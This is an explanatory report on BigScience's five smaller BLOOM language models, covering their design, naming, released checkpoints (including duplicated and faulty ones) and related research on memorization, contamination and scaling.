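# BLOOM's smaller language models and their intermediate training checkpoints

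## How the five smaller models were built, 2021–2022

BLOOM is a family of language models that BigScience, an open research collaboration, released in 2022. The main model has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 natural and 13 programming languages. BigScience also trained five smaller models, with about 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same text and with nearly the same design. These are much easier to work with because they take up less space. The smallest model's parameters take up about one gigabyte, compared with 329 gigabytes for the main model.

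BigScience began in 2021, after the French computing agency GENCI granted it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer south of Paris. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, coordinated the project, at first with French researchers in language processing and then with a wider international group. The BigScience Workshop's *BLOOM* (2024) reports that over 1,200 people registered and hundreds contributed directly to the project's releases. The goal was a large model that outsiders could study. At the time, a few well-funded companies built most such models, often kept them private and trained them mainly on English. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) estimates that the grant was worth €3 million and dates the main training run from 11 March to 6 July 2022.

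### Tokens, parameters, steps and checkpoints

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the preceding text. A token is a unit of text such as a word or a piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole passage. The model computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has.

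A language model is trained in many small steps. In each step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the training algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters at a particular step, and the last checkpoint is normally the finished model. Researchers can use an intermediate checkpoint, from partway through training, to test what the model could do after training on, for example, a tenth of its text.

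The smallest BLOOM model uses a batch size of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 524,288 tokens. At that size, training on 341 billion tokens should take about 650,000 steps. In the commit history of BigScience's *bloom-560m*, the 341-billion-token checkpoint is at step 659,500. The slightly higher step count is consistent with a run that began with smaller batches, as BigScience's earlier test runs did.

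### Sizes and settings

In the table below, the hidden size is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. Attention heads are the parallel units in each layer that combine information from earlier tokens. The peak learning rate sets how large the corrections to the model's weights can get. All figures come from the *BLOOM* paper, and the last row shows the main model for comparison.

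| Model | Parameters | Layers | Hidden size | Attention heads | Batch size (sequences) | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 559M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 256 | 0.0003 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 1,065M | 24 | 1,536 | 16 | 256 | 0.00025 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 1,722M | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 512 | 0.0002 |
| BLOOM-3B | 3,003M | 30 | 2,560 | 32 | 512 | 0.00016 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 7,069M | 30 | 4,096 | 32 | 512 | 0.00012 |
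| BLOOM (176B) | 176,247M | 70 | 14,336 | 112 | 2,048 | 0.00006 |

The depths and widths of the small models roughly follow OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT. BigScience departed from them for the 3B and 7.1B models only to fit its training setup. Batch sizes differ across the family, so comparing checkpoints from different models requires matching token counts rather than step numbers. At step 100,000, the 560M model had been trained on about 52 billion tokens and the 7.1B model on about 105 billion.

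BigScience trained all six models on ROOTS, a 1.61-terabyte corpus it assembled from 498 datasets. English makes up about 30% of the text, simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%, while all the Niger-Congo languages together make up about 0.03%.

The models also share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It starts from single bytes, so it can represent any character in any script, and merges frequent combinations into longer units. BigScience tried vocabularies of 150,000 and 250,000 items and chose the larger so that no language would need many more tokens per word than with a tokenizer built for that language alone. The shared tokenizer used fewer tokens per word than the single-language one for French (1.17 against 1.30), the same number for English, and more for Arabic (1.34 against 1.16). The large vocabulary also makes the sizes of the small models hard to interpret.

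Every model takes sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and represents word order with ALiBi (attention with linear biases). ALiBi lowers the score that determines how much a token draws on an earlier one, in proportion to the distance between them and at a different rate for each attention head. The rates come from a fixed formula, so ALiBi adds no parameters.

BigScience trained the small models in float16 and the main one in bfloat16. Both formats store a number in 16 bits, but large values can overflow in float16, while bfloat16 gives up some precision to cover the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The loss (the measure of prediction error) of a 104-billion-parameter test model had spiked and failed to recover, and BigScience suspected that float16 was the cause.

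BigScience also trained the small models on less text than the main model, 341 billion tokens (about one pass through ROOTS) rather than 366 billion. The main model's last 25 billion tokens were repeated data, which BigScience added after new research suggested that large models needed more text than people had thought. A comparison of the 7.1B and 176B models therefore reflects differences in number format and amount of training text as well as size.

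### Why bloom-560m used to be bloom-350m

Each of the five models has had two names. The examples in version 4.21.1 of Hugging Face's *BLOOM* documentation still load the smallest as bloom-350m. The other four were originally named bloom-760m, bloom-1b3, bloom-2b5 and bloom-6b3, and in the current version they are bloom-1b1, bloom-1b7, bloom-3b and bloom-7b1. The models stayed the same size, but their parameters were counted differently, and the difference lies in the embedding parameters.

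A language model looks up a vector for each token in a table with one row per vocabulary item and one column per unit of hidden size. In bloom-560m, this table has 250,880 rows and 1,024 columns, or 256,901,120 parameters. Muennighoff gave the same figure in *Update README.md*, an edit to the model's card (its public description), and put the model's total at 559,214,592 parameters, of which the table makes up 46%.

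The model's shape determines the number of remaining parameters. A layer of hidden size h has 4h² parameters in the attention matrices, 8h² in the feed-forward network, and 13h in biases and normalization, for a total of 12h² + 13h. With h = 1,024, this comes to 12,596,224 per layer and 302,309,376 for 24 layers. Two more normalization steps, one before the first layer and one after the last, add 4,096. Adding the embedding table brings the total to 559,214,592, which matches the figure on the model card.

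The old names of the five small models all match the sizes given by a formula in *tr8 104B wide*, BigScience's notes on the 104-billion-parameter test model. The formula includes an embedding table for a vocabulary of only 50,257 items, the size of GPT-2's English vocabulary, and a table of 2,048 learned positions, which BLOOM does not have. Leaving out the embedding table altogether would not explain the names, because the smallest model would then have been "300m".

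| Current name | First name | Size by the older formula | Embedding parameters | All other parameters | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bloom-560m | bloom-350m | 356M | 257M | 302M | 46% |
| bloom-1b1 | bloom-760m | 760M | 385M | 680M | 36% |
| bloom-1b7 | bloom-1b3 | 1,316M | 514M | 1,209M | 30% |
| bloom-3b | bloom-2b5 | 2,494M | 642M | 2,360M | 21% |
| bloom-7b1 | bloom-6b3 | 6,256M | 1,028M | 6,041M | 15% |

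The old names were probably based on parameter counts that assumed an English-sized vocabulary, while the models' multilingual vocabulary is about five times as large. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it matches in all five cases, which is unlikely to be chance. The discrepancy is barely noticeable in the 176B model, where embeddings account for 3.6 billion parameters, or 2% of the total, according to Muennighoff's *Add exact param counts*.

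The embedding table has 250,880 rows, 200 more than the tokenizer has items. The *BLOOM* paper gives the vocabulary size as 250,680, and the same passage mentions 200 tokens that BigScience reserved for future use, which account for the difference. BigScience also required the table's size to be divisible by 128 for efficiency on its processors, a condition that only the larger number meets. The smallest model's configuration file also lists 250,880, and a November 2022 edit to BigScience's *bloom-560m* card added a note on the "padded vocab size during training".

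The old labels remain in places. The training log of the 560M model is still named "350M". In *Update README.md*, Muennighoff replaced "6.3B" on the card of the largest of the five models with the exact count of 7,069,016,064, but the new link to the training logs pointed to a "2B5" run, which by its name belongs to the 3B model. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a chart with a third set of sizes, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 2.4 and 6.0 billion, which leave out the embedding table. The smallest model can therefore appear as 0.3B, 350M or 560M.

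The right parameter count depends on its use. The full count is needed to work out whether a model fits in memory, but research on how performance grows with size usually excludes the embedding table. This makes a considerable difference, as bloom-7b1 is 12.6 times as large as bloom-560m by total parameters but 20 times as large without the tables. Comparisons between model families are distorted more. Going by their names, bloom-560m is more than a third larger than Pythia-410M, which belongs to an English-language family that the research group EleutherAI published in 2023. But both models have 24 layers and a hidden size of 1,024, so each has about 302 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables, in the layers that do most of the processing.

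(The embedding parameters are not idle, to be clear. BLOOM uses the same table a second time at the output, where it compares its final vector with every row to score the possible next tokens.)

### What the small models were for

BigScience gave a general purpose and a specific one for the smaller models. The general one is in *BLOOM LM* (2022), the card of the 1.1B model, which says the model was meant to "enable public research on large language models". This is weak evidence about why BigScience wanted these five sizes, since much of the card seems to be carried over from the main model. It lists the main run's 384 processors and gives the same start time, 11:42 on 11 March 2022, as the cards of the 560M and 7.1B models. The cards are therefore also unreliable on when the small models were trained and on what hardware. The commit history of BigScience's *bloom-560m* is better evidence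 of timing, and shows that the smallest model had finished training on its 341 billion tokens by early July 2022.

The five models were built to find out how scale affects a model's handling of many languages. Le Scao and colleagues tracked each model's loss on held-out text in each language. For well-represented languages, the loss fell at similar rates with added computation, though from different starting levels. In the models under a billion parameters (not counting embeddings), the loss for three scarce languages, Malayalam, Odia and Telugu, rose near the end of training. The largest of the five improved smoothly in every language. Because the models were not seeing repeated text, Le Scao and colleagues thought overfitting unlikely. They suspected that the smaller models lacked the capacity for so many languages, and that the common languages were overwriting the rare ones. Neither the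 card nor this experiment was about memorization.

These five are easy to confuse with earlier models that BigScience trained to choose BLOOM's design. The earlier ones were ablation models, which are nearly identical except for one component, so that researchers can compare the effect of changing it. Most had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 112 billion tokens, usually of English text from outside ROOTS. Le Scao and colleagues tested them on 27 tasks without any task-specific training, where guessing would score 33.3%. ALiBi averaged 43.7%, compared with 41.7% for learned position vectors and 41.5% for rotary embeddings, another common method. BigScience also fitted a scaling law to English models of several sizes, which helped it choose the main model's size.

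In BigScience's ablations, adding a normalization step right after the embedding table lowered the average score from 43.5% to 42.2%. BigScience still used the step in BLOOM, including the small models, because it had made the 104-billion-parameter test run more stable. The small models may have lost some performance to a step they did not need, although they were trained in float16, the less stable format. This step and their oversized vocabulary make them closer to scaled-down copies of the 176B model than to the best small models BigScience could have made.

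The two sets of models have overlapping labels. The English models in the scaling study include sizes of 350M, 760M and 1.3B, which were also the original names of three BLOOM models. In *Slurm training script*, a user called malteos asked which script had trained the 1.7B model and first suggested "tr12-1B3-oscar", but the correct script was "tr11b-1B3-ml". The prefix "tr11" marks BLOOM's own runs. BigScience's list of its earlier experiments has many other runs labelled 350M or 1B3. Two of these have "alibi" in their names but, according to BigScience's note, never used ALiBi.

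## What was released, and which checkpoints proved faulty

The script that malteos was looking for is a small part of the release. BigScience published the finished weights (parameter values) of all five small models, eight intermediate checkpoints for each, optimizer states, training code, logs and part of the corpus. These files are spread over many repositories, some still under the models' old names.

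### Weights, checkpoints and optimizer states

Anyone can use the final weights to run a model, fine-tune it or examine its internals, but the files BigScience first uploaded were not final. It uploaded the smallest model in May 2022 with a warning that it was an intermediate checkpoint, and replaced it with the fully trained version on 2 July. The commit history of BigScience's *bloom-7b1* (2022) shows that the largest of the five was replaced in the same way on 6 August. Researchers who downloaded either model in June 2022 got a partly trained version, so an experiment from that summer is hard to interpret without knowing which version it used.

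The intermediate checkpoints have their own repositories. The one for the 560M model, BigScience's *bloom-560m-intermediate*, dates from 7 August 2022. All five models have checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 10,000. After that, the 560M and 1.1B models have one every 100,000 steps up to 600,000, and the other three have one every 50,000 steps up to 300,000. According to BigScience's card for the 1.1B model, users choose a step by adding a label such as "global_step1000" when they load the model.

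These files hold only the parameters. The one in BigScience's *bloom-1b1-intermediate* is 2.13 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of the model's 1,065 million parameters, with no room for anything else. The parameters are enough to test a checkpoint but not to resume training exactly. The training algorithm, Adam, also keeps an optimizer state, which consists of two running averages for each parameter. One is of its recent gradients (the directions and sizes of the suggested corrections) and the other is of their squares. Adam uses both to calculate the next correction. Without them, a resumed run has to rebuild the averages and will diverge from the original.

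BigScience's *bloom-7b1-optimizer-states* contains optimizer states from the end of training, at steps 325,750 and 337,500. The later step is that of the finished model. An outsider can therefore continue training bloom-7b1 from its last step, but cannot go back to step 100,000, for example, and rerun training from there with one thing changed.

BigScience published a checkpoint of the 176B model every 5,000 steps, or about every 21 billion tokens at full batch size, compared with about every 52 billion for most of the small models' checkpoints. But each checkpoint's weights take up 329 gigabytes, so few groups could work through the whole series.

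### Code, logs, corpus and licences

The training code is a version of Megatron-DeepSpeed, a framework for training one model across many processors. The scripts that launched each run are also public and give the exact settings. The logs record what happened between checkpoints. BigScience's *tr11f-6B3-logs* contains chart data and a 225-megabyte text log from the 7.1B run. BigScience's *tr11d-760M-logs* has a 313-megabyte text log, and *tr11c-2B5-logs* has a 196-megabyte one. Judging by their names, these belong to the 1.1B and 3B models, respectively.

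BigScience also listed checkpoints for the earlier ablation models, but it mostly gives their locations as paths on the supercomputer's own storage, which outsiders cannot use.

The corpus, ROOTS, is the least open part of the release. According to the *BLOOM* paper, BigScience could distribute only 223 of its 498 components because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the organisations that supplied them. Researchers with a relevant project could apply for access to the rest through a sign-up form. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the release of the 223 as gated, with access limited to people who commit to BigScience's ethical charter. The 223 are 45% of the components, but components vary in size, so their share of the text could be quite different.

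Laurençon and colleagues also released their data-processing tools. About 38% of ROOTS comes from OSCAR, a collection of web text, and they published the code they used to filter it and the cutoff values for each language. An outsider could use these to rebuild that part of the corpus approximately. Copying ROOTS exactly would be much harder. For example, a bug in the processing of the GitHub code left only files under GPL licences, and an exact copy would have to repeat the bug. Approximate text is good enough for many purposes, but a test for memorization needs the exact passages the model was trained on.

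BigScience released the code under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. It released the weights, including the intermediate checkpoints, under a Responsible AI License, which makes them free to use but sets 13 restrictions on what people may do with them. The restrictions also apply to models fine-tuned from BLOOM or trained on its outputs.

### Turning steps into tokens

At full batch size, a step covers 524,288 tokens for the 560M and 1.1B models and twice as many for the other three, so step 100,000 corresponds to 52 billion tokens for the first two and 105 billion for the rest.

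Multiplying steps by batch size gives 345.8 billion tokens for the 560M model (659,500 steps), rather than 341 billion, and 353.9 billion for the 7.1B model (337,500 steps). Both figures are somewhat too high, probably because the runs began with smaller batches.

The size of these gaps is a clue to how the batches grew. BigScience planned to raise the batch size of its largest runs gradually over the first 9,765,625 sequences, about 20 billion tokens. If the small models did the same, starting from 192 sequences per batch and adding 32 at a time, the 560M model would have reached 341.0 billion tokens at its last step and the 7.1B model 340.8 billion. The starting size and the increments are a reconstruction, but they account for both totals.

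If this is right, there is a simple correction for any checkpoint from after the ramp-up, which would have ended by step 50,000 in every model: multiply as before, then subtract 5 billion tokens for the two smallest models or 13 billion for the other three. Step 100,000 becomes about 48 billion tokens for the 560M model and 92 billion for the 7.1B model. This makes little difference late in training but a lot at the beginning. Step 10,000 of the 7.1B model multiplies out to 10.5 billion tokens, when the true number would be about 4.3 billion. The public logs should settle the matter, since Megatron-DeepSpeed normally prints how many sequences a run has processed. (Equal token counts still don't mean equal text, because the models did not all read the corpus in the same order.)

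Percentages of training completed can also be misleading. In *Training steps*, malteos asked how far training had got for an early upload of the 7.1B model. The answer was about 36%, or around step 155,000, assuming a full run of roughly 430,000 steps. But BigScience stopped the run at 337,500 steps, so the upload was about 46% of the way through.

### A learning-rate schedule that stopped early

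Checkpoints from the same run also differ in learning rate. BigScience raised it to its peak over the first 375 million tokens and then lowered it along a cosine curve, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. Leaving out the short warm-up, the rate after t billion tokens is

rate(t) = minimum + ½ × (peak − minimum) × (1 + cos(πt / 410))

The minimum learning rate was 0.00001 for all five small models. The formula uses 410 because BigScience planned the decay over 410 billion tokens, the most it would train on if it had enough computing time. It stopped training the small models at 341 billion tokens, where the formula gives the 560M model a rate of 0.00003, a tenth of its peak but three times the planned minimum. The 7.1B model ended at about 0.0000175, or 15% of its peak.

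No BLOOM checkpoint, including the last, therefore comes from a completed learning rate schedule. Models usually improve as the learning rate approaches its minimum, when smaller corrections let the parameters settle, so the final small models are probably a little worse than they would have been if BigScience had planned the decay over 341 billion tokens.

The effect is larger for the intermediate checkpoints. At step 300,000, the 560M model had trained on about 150 billion tokens, and its learning rate was still about 70% of the peak. If BigScience had planned from the outset to train the model on only 150 billion tokens, it would have finished with a much lower learning rate and probably made better predictions. This checkpoint is therefore a poor substitute for a model trained on less text. When a score rises between steps 300,000 and 600,000, some of the gain may come from the falling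 learning rate rather than the additional text.

The optimizer states make it possible, in principle, to complete the training schedule for bloom-7b1, which would take another 69 billion tokens, or about 66,000 steps. Using the original corpus would only repeat text from earlier in training, and outsiders would first need access to all of it.

### The duplicate checkpoints

Around May 2023, a user called TingchenFu opened a discussion in BigScience's *bloom-560m-intermediate* whose title suggested that the checkpoints at steps 500,000 and 600,000 might be wrong.

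In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) used the three smallest BLOOM models to study how languages come to share neurons. They discovered that the 560M model's checkpoint for step 500,000 was a duplicate of the one for step 10,000, and that the 1.7B model had two pairs of duplicate checkpoints. They removed both checkpoints in each pair, which left 6 valid checkpoints for the 560M model, 8 for the 1.1B and 4 for the 1.7B.

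In September 2026, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann reported in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* that 10 of the 40 checkpoints across all five models form five byte-identical pairs. Three are the pairs that Wang and colleagues found, and the other two are in the 3B and 7.1B models, one in each. The table gives steps in thousands.

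| Model | Usable checkpoints | Usable steps | Identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 6 of 8 | 1, 100, 200, 300, 400, 600 (suspect) | 10 and 500 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 8 of 8 | 1, 10, 100, 200, 300, 400 (suspect), 500, 600 | none |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 4 of 8 | 50, 100, 150, 200 | 1 and 10; 250 and 300 |
| BLOOM-3B | 6 of 8 | 1, 10, 50, 100, 150, 300 | 200 and 250 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 6 of 8 | 1, 10, 50, 150, 250, 300 | 100 and 200 |

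Checkpoints from two different steps of a run would not match in every parameter, so at least one label in each pair must be wrong. The error presumably happened when BigScience converted or uploaded the files, not during training. The final weights are in separate repositories, and neither group reported a problem with them.

The faulty checkpoints limit comparisons between models more than the loss of a quarter of the files suggests. BigScience seems to have chosen the steps so that checkpoints would line up across the family. At full batch size, step 100,000 of the two smallest models matches step 50,000 of the other three, step 200,000 matches step 100,000, and so on up to 600,000 and 300,000. That should have given six points at which to compare all five models, but only two, at roughly 50 and 150 billion tokens, survive in every model. The 1.7B model is the worst affected, with no usable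 checkpoints before step 50,000 or between step 200,000 and the finished model.

Holmström and colleagues also dropped both checkpoints in every pair, because they could not tell which step was correct. This is safe, but some of the files are probably still usable. The 560M model had processed about 4 billion tokens after 10,000 steps and about 257 billion after 500,000. Its loss would be very different at those two points, so comparing the file's loss with the training log should show which step is correct, if either is. The same test should work for steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 1.7B model. It would be less reliable for steps 200,000 and 250,000 of the 3B model, where the loss would differ less.

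Wang and colleagues found that the two checkpoints marked as suspect behave like broken models, though they are not copies of other files. After fine-tuning on English examples, the 560M model at step 600,000 and the 1.1B model at step 400,000 scored close to chance in most other languages, and they had also got worse in English. Wang and colleagues considered an error in saving the checkpoints. They also took seriously the possibility that the models had really got worse for a time during training, since other researchers had seen a similar drop in XLM-R, an earlier multilingual model.

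A bad file seems more likely, at least for the 560M model. Wang and colleagues also examined the finished version, only 59,500 steps later, and found the usual sharing of neurons between languages. If the model had really collapsed, it would have had to recover within those steps, or about 31 billion tokens. The late rise in loss that Le Scao and colleagues reported was limited to a few low-resource languages. An outsider could also check the training log, where a collapse in English should be visible around step 600,000.

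Comparing file contents cannot catch this kind of fault, and both checkpoints are among the 30 that Holmström and colleagues kept. Their findings also suggest that BigScience had still not replaced the duplicates more than three years after TingchenFu's warning. Anyone using the series should compare the files' checksums (short codes computed from their contents) and measure each checkpoint's loss on ordinary English text before drawing conclusions from a sudden drop.

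## Memorization and scaling research from 2023

Most early research on how models change during training used checkpoints that outsiders could not get. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) argued in *Pythia* that this lack of access was why so little was known about how a model's size relates to the course of its training. For example, one group had followed Meta's OPT models through training, but fewer than ten of the OPT checkpoints were public. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who measured memorization across model sizes in 2022, had to use GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family whose models differed slightly in their training data and its order.

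Biderman and colleagues considered whether BLOOM, whose checkpoints had been public since August 2022, could fill the gap, and decided that it could not.

### BLOOM against Pythia's requirements

The research required a family of models with public weights and training data, and a consistent design across sizes that differ by several orders of magnitude. Every model also had to be trained on the same text in the same order, with checkpoints that researchers could match to the exact text used up to that point.

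BLOOM has the range of model sizes this research needs, but its checkpoints and training data posed problems. Biderman and colleagues counted eight checkpoints for BLOOM because they scored each model family by the member with the fewest, so the denser series for the 176B model did not raise the count. Researchers had to apply for access to ROOTS, the training corpus, and BigScience had hinted that the full corpus might not stay available indefinitely. The order of the training text was only "mostly" known and consistent. When a training run diverged, BigScience returned to an earlier point and skipped the text that had caused the divergence, which left small, undocumented differences between the models.

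EleutherAI trained Pythia to avoid these problems. The family has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile (a public collection of mostly English text) and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and a public tool reconstructs the contents of every batch. Each has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps and one from every thousandth step. The evenly spaced checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, compared with about 52 billion for most of the small BLOOM models' checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues considered using a multilingual corpus and thought ROOTS was a good candidate, but it was not public when they started training.

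The three experiments in the Pythia paper have different requirements, so BLOOM's shortcomings matter more for some than for others. One tested whether models memorize late text more than early text. Some of the researchers had expected this, because a model has less time to absorb text that comes near the end of training. But the distribution of memorized passages across the 12B model's training data closely matched a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. This experiment needs only a finished model and the exact order of its training text, so BLOOM's shortage of checkpoints would not have been an obstacle, but its undocumented skips would have been.

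Another experiment does need many checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues compared how often a question's key terms had appeared in the training text with how accurately the model answered. In models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, a correlation emerged after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. With BLOOM's checkpoints, researchers could locate such a change only to within about 15% of training.

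The last experiment was a rerun of the final 21 billion tokens of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender stereotyping on one test. A rerun like this requires an optimizer state saved before the end of training. The nearest equivalent in BLOOM is the earlier of the 7.1B model's two optimizer states, from about 12 billion tokens before the end. The rerun would also need the original training text in its original order.

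### Can anyone predict what a model will memorize?

A developer may want to know whether a large model will memorize particular data, such as medical records, before paying to train it. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could predict this with less compute by training a smaller model on the same data or by examining the large model partway through training.

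They used a strict definition of memorization. A string is k-extractible if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens that come before it. The model has to generate greedily, which means always choosing the most probable next token. They also defined a memorization score, the fraction of tokens in the continuation that match the original at the same position:

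score = (number of matching positions) / (length of the continuation)

In one of their invented examples, the prompt is "The case defendant is" and the training text continues "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud", which is ten tokens counting the full stop. A model that produces all ten scores 1, and the string is 4-extractible because the prompt has four tokens. A model that produces "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax" scores only 0.3 because only the first three tokens are in the right position, even though most of the right words appear.

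The experiments used 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations, and counted a sequence as memorized only if it scored 1. They covered only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, about 3% of the text. Running a model over text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so testing all of the text at seven checkpoints would have taken more compute than the original training.

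This group had obtained access to ROOTS, so the corpus did not rule out BLOOM. They chose Pythia because all its models were trained on the same data in a public order, and because "some BLOOM models only have three partially-trained checkpoints". The count of three is hard to reconcile with the eight reported in the Pythia paper, which shares several authors with this group's paper, or with the eight that BigScience's repositories list for each small model. Faulty files do not explain the discrepancy, since even the 1.7B model has four usable checkpoints.

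The half of the study that predicts a large model's memorization from a small one's could have used BLOOM. It requires only finished models trained on the same text, as BLOOM's five small models were.

The results are reported as precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages memorized by the predictor that the finished 12B model also memorized. Recall is the share of passages memorized by the 12B model that the predictor also memorized. A developer who wants to prevent a model from memorizing certain passages needs high recall, because they would discover a missed passage only after the expensive training run. The compute column below is a rough estimate based on model size and training length.

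| Predictor | Share of the 12B model's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, finished | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Pythia-410M, finished | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| Pythia-1B, finished | 8% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B, finished | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Pythia-12B, first tested checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Pythia-12B, fourth tested checkpoint | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
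| Pythia-12B, sixth tested checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a small model memorizes a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. The reverse does not hold: the 70M model missed four-fifths of what the 12B model memorized, and even the 6.9B model missed a fifth. Stopping the large run early was no bargain either. At 58% of the compute, the finished 6.9B model caught more than the partly trained 12B model did, although the comparison is not exact because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million training sequences. (An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints, which Biderman and colleagues traced to an error in their analysis code.)

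Dividing recall by precision in the same figures gives the number of passages a smaller model memorized as a percentage of the number the 12B model memorized. This rises with model size, from about 21% for the 70M model to 90% for the 6.9B model. These results all come from one model family trained on one corpus. Biderman and colleagues considered no other family suitable for repeating the full analysis, so it remains unknown whether BLOOM's memorization is equally hard to predict.

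### Searching BLOOM's training text

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a public search engine that covers BLOOM's entire training corpus, including the parts BigScience could not distribute. Users can search for an exact string or for similar passages. The engine returns snippets of around 128 words with personal information masked, so people can check whether a sentence appears in the corpus without being able to copy the corpus itself.

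Searching ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, can show whether a suspicious output is a copy. Piktus and colleagues found that BLOOM correctly completed the "To be or not to be" speech from *Hamlet* but failed on a less famous quotation from *Macbeth*. ROOTS contained at least 47 sources for the *Hamlet* speech and at least 7 for the *Macbeth* quotation. This fits other evidence that repetition encourages memorization, though two quotations are only an illustration. The ending BLOOM invented for the *Macbeth* line did not appear in the corpus, so it was not copied word for word.

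The tool also revealed a problem with XNLI, a test in 15 languages in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. According to Piktus and colleagues, searches had already shown that BLOOM should not be evaluated on XNLI, because scores might reflect memory of the test. They give no figure for the overlap, so it is unclear how much the scores are inflated. Contamination could especially distort comparisons between model sizes. If larger BLOOM models memorize more, as larger Pythia models do, it would exaggerate the benefit of size.

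### Memorization in BLOOM itself

A systematic measurement of how much ROOTS text the BLOOM models reproduce is hard to find. The closest studies use BLOOMZ, a set of BLOOM models further trained to follow instructions in many languages.

*Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023) includes a test of whether models, including BLOOMZ at 560M, 3B and 7.1B, can complete proverbs. Since proverbs have fixed wording, the paper reasonably takes a correct completion to mean that the model has probably seen the proverb before. However, the test cannot show whether the model learned it from ROOTS or from the later instruction data.

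In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested BLOOMZ on FLORES-200, a translation benchmark that was part of its instruction data and has the same sentences in about 200 languages. They had the 7.1B model translate the benchmark's 997 development sentences between 15 languages and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. BLOOMZ often scored between 40 and 90 when translating into eight of the languages, while Llama-3.1-8B, which had no reported training on FLORES, reached 30 to 40 only in a few directions. When BLOOMZ translated other texts from English into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil, its scores fell to almost zero, so it had been recalling the reference translations and could barely translate into those languages.

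BLOOMZ could recall training data even when the prompt did not match it. Tan and colleagues replaced the source sentences with versions that Llama had translated from Portuguese, and BLOOMZ still scored above 60 when translating from five major languages into Tamil. A test that prompts only with exact training text, such as k-extractibility, would miss this kind of recall.

They also suggest detecting memorization by changing the names in a sentence and checking whether the translation score drops. When they replaced every name, BLOOMZ lost 10 to 20 points. This evidence is less convincing because Llama lost about 10 points in the same test. A correct translation of a changed sentence no longer matches the old reference, so some of the drop would occur in any model.

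Research on memorization across languages has mostly used models other than BLOOM. For *Shared Path*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed public models with broad language coverage and fully disclosed training data. BLOOM, with 46 languages and a partly closed corpus, was a poor fit. They chose mT5 and mGPT, whose training corpus covers over 100 languages, and studied 95 of them. More training text in a language did not lead to more memorization. In one mGPT model, the correlation was slightly negative (-0.13), and more strongly negative (-0.24) when they compared each language only with similar ones. In *Memorization is Language-Sensitive*, Satvaty, Visman and colleagues (2025) used Pythia for a multilingual study, although its training text is mostly English. They also found that the amount of data available in a language was not the main influence on verbatim memorization.

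### What five sizes can show about scaling

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five values from a set of trained models. BigScience trained all five small models on the same 341 billion tokens, so the last term is the same for each and cannot be separated from E. The finished models can be used to estimate α, which sets how quickly loss falls with size, though five points leave a lot of uncertainty. They cannot be used to estimate β. Without it, nobody can work out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text.

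Because the models were all trained on the same number of tokens, the smaller ones saw more text for their size, from about 610 tokens per parameter for the 560M model down to 48 for the 7.1B model. A well-known rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter.

(The scaling law that BigScience used to plan BLOOM came from separate English models, so it is not evidence about these five.)

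Intermediate checkpoints may offer a way around the problem, since each has a different D, but they can perform worse than models trained separately on the same amount of text. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and compared them with checkpoints at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints scored only about 0.3 percentage points lower on standard language tests. The gap was much larger in mathematics after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same 100,000 examples. With 16 attempts at each of the easiest problems, the model trained on 40 billion tokens solved 18.0%, and the matching checkpoint solved 9.4%. Qi and colleagues attributed this mainly to the learning rate, which was still high when they took the checkpoints.

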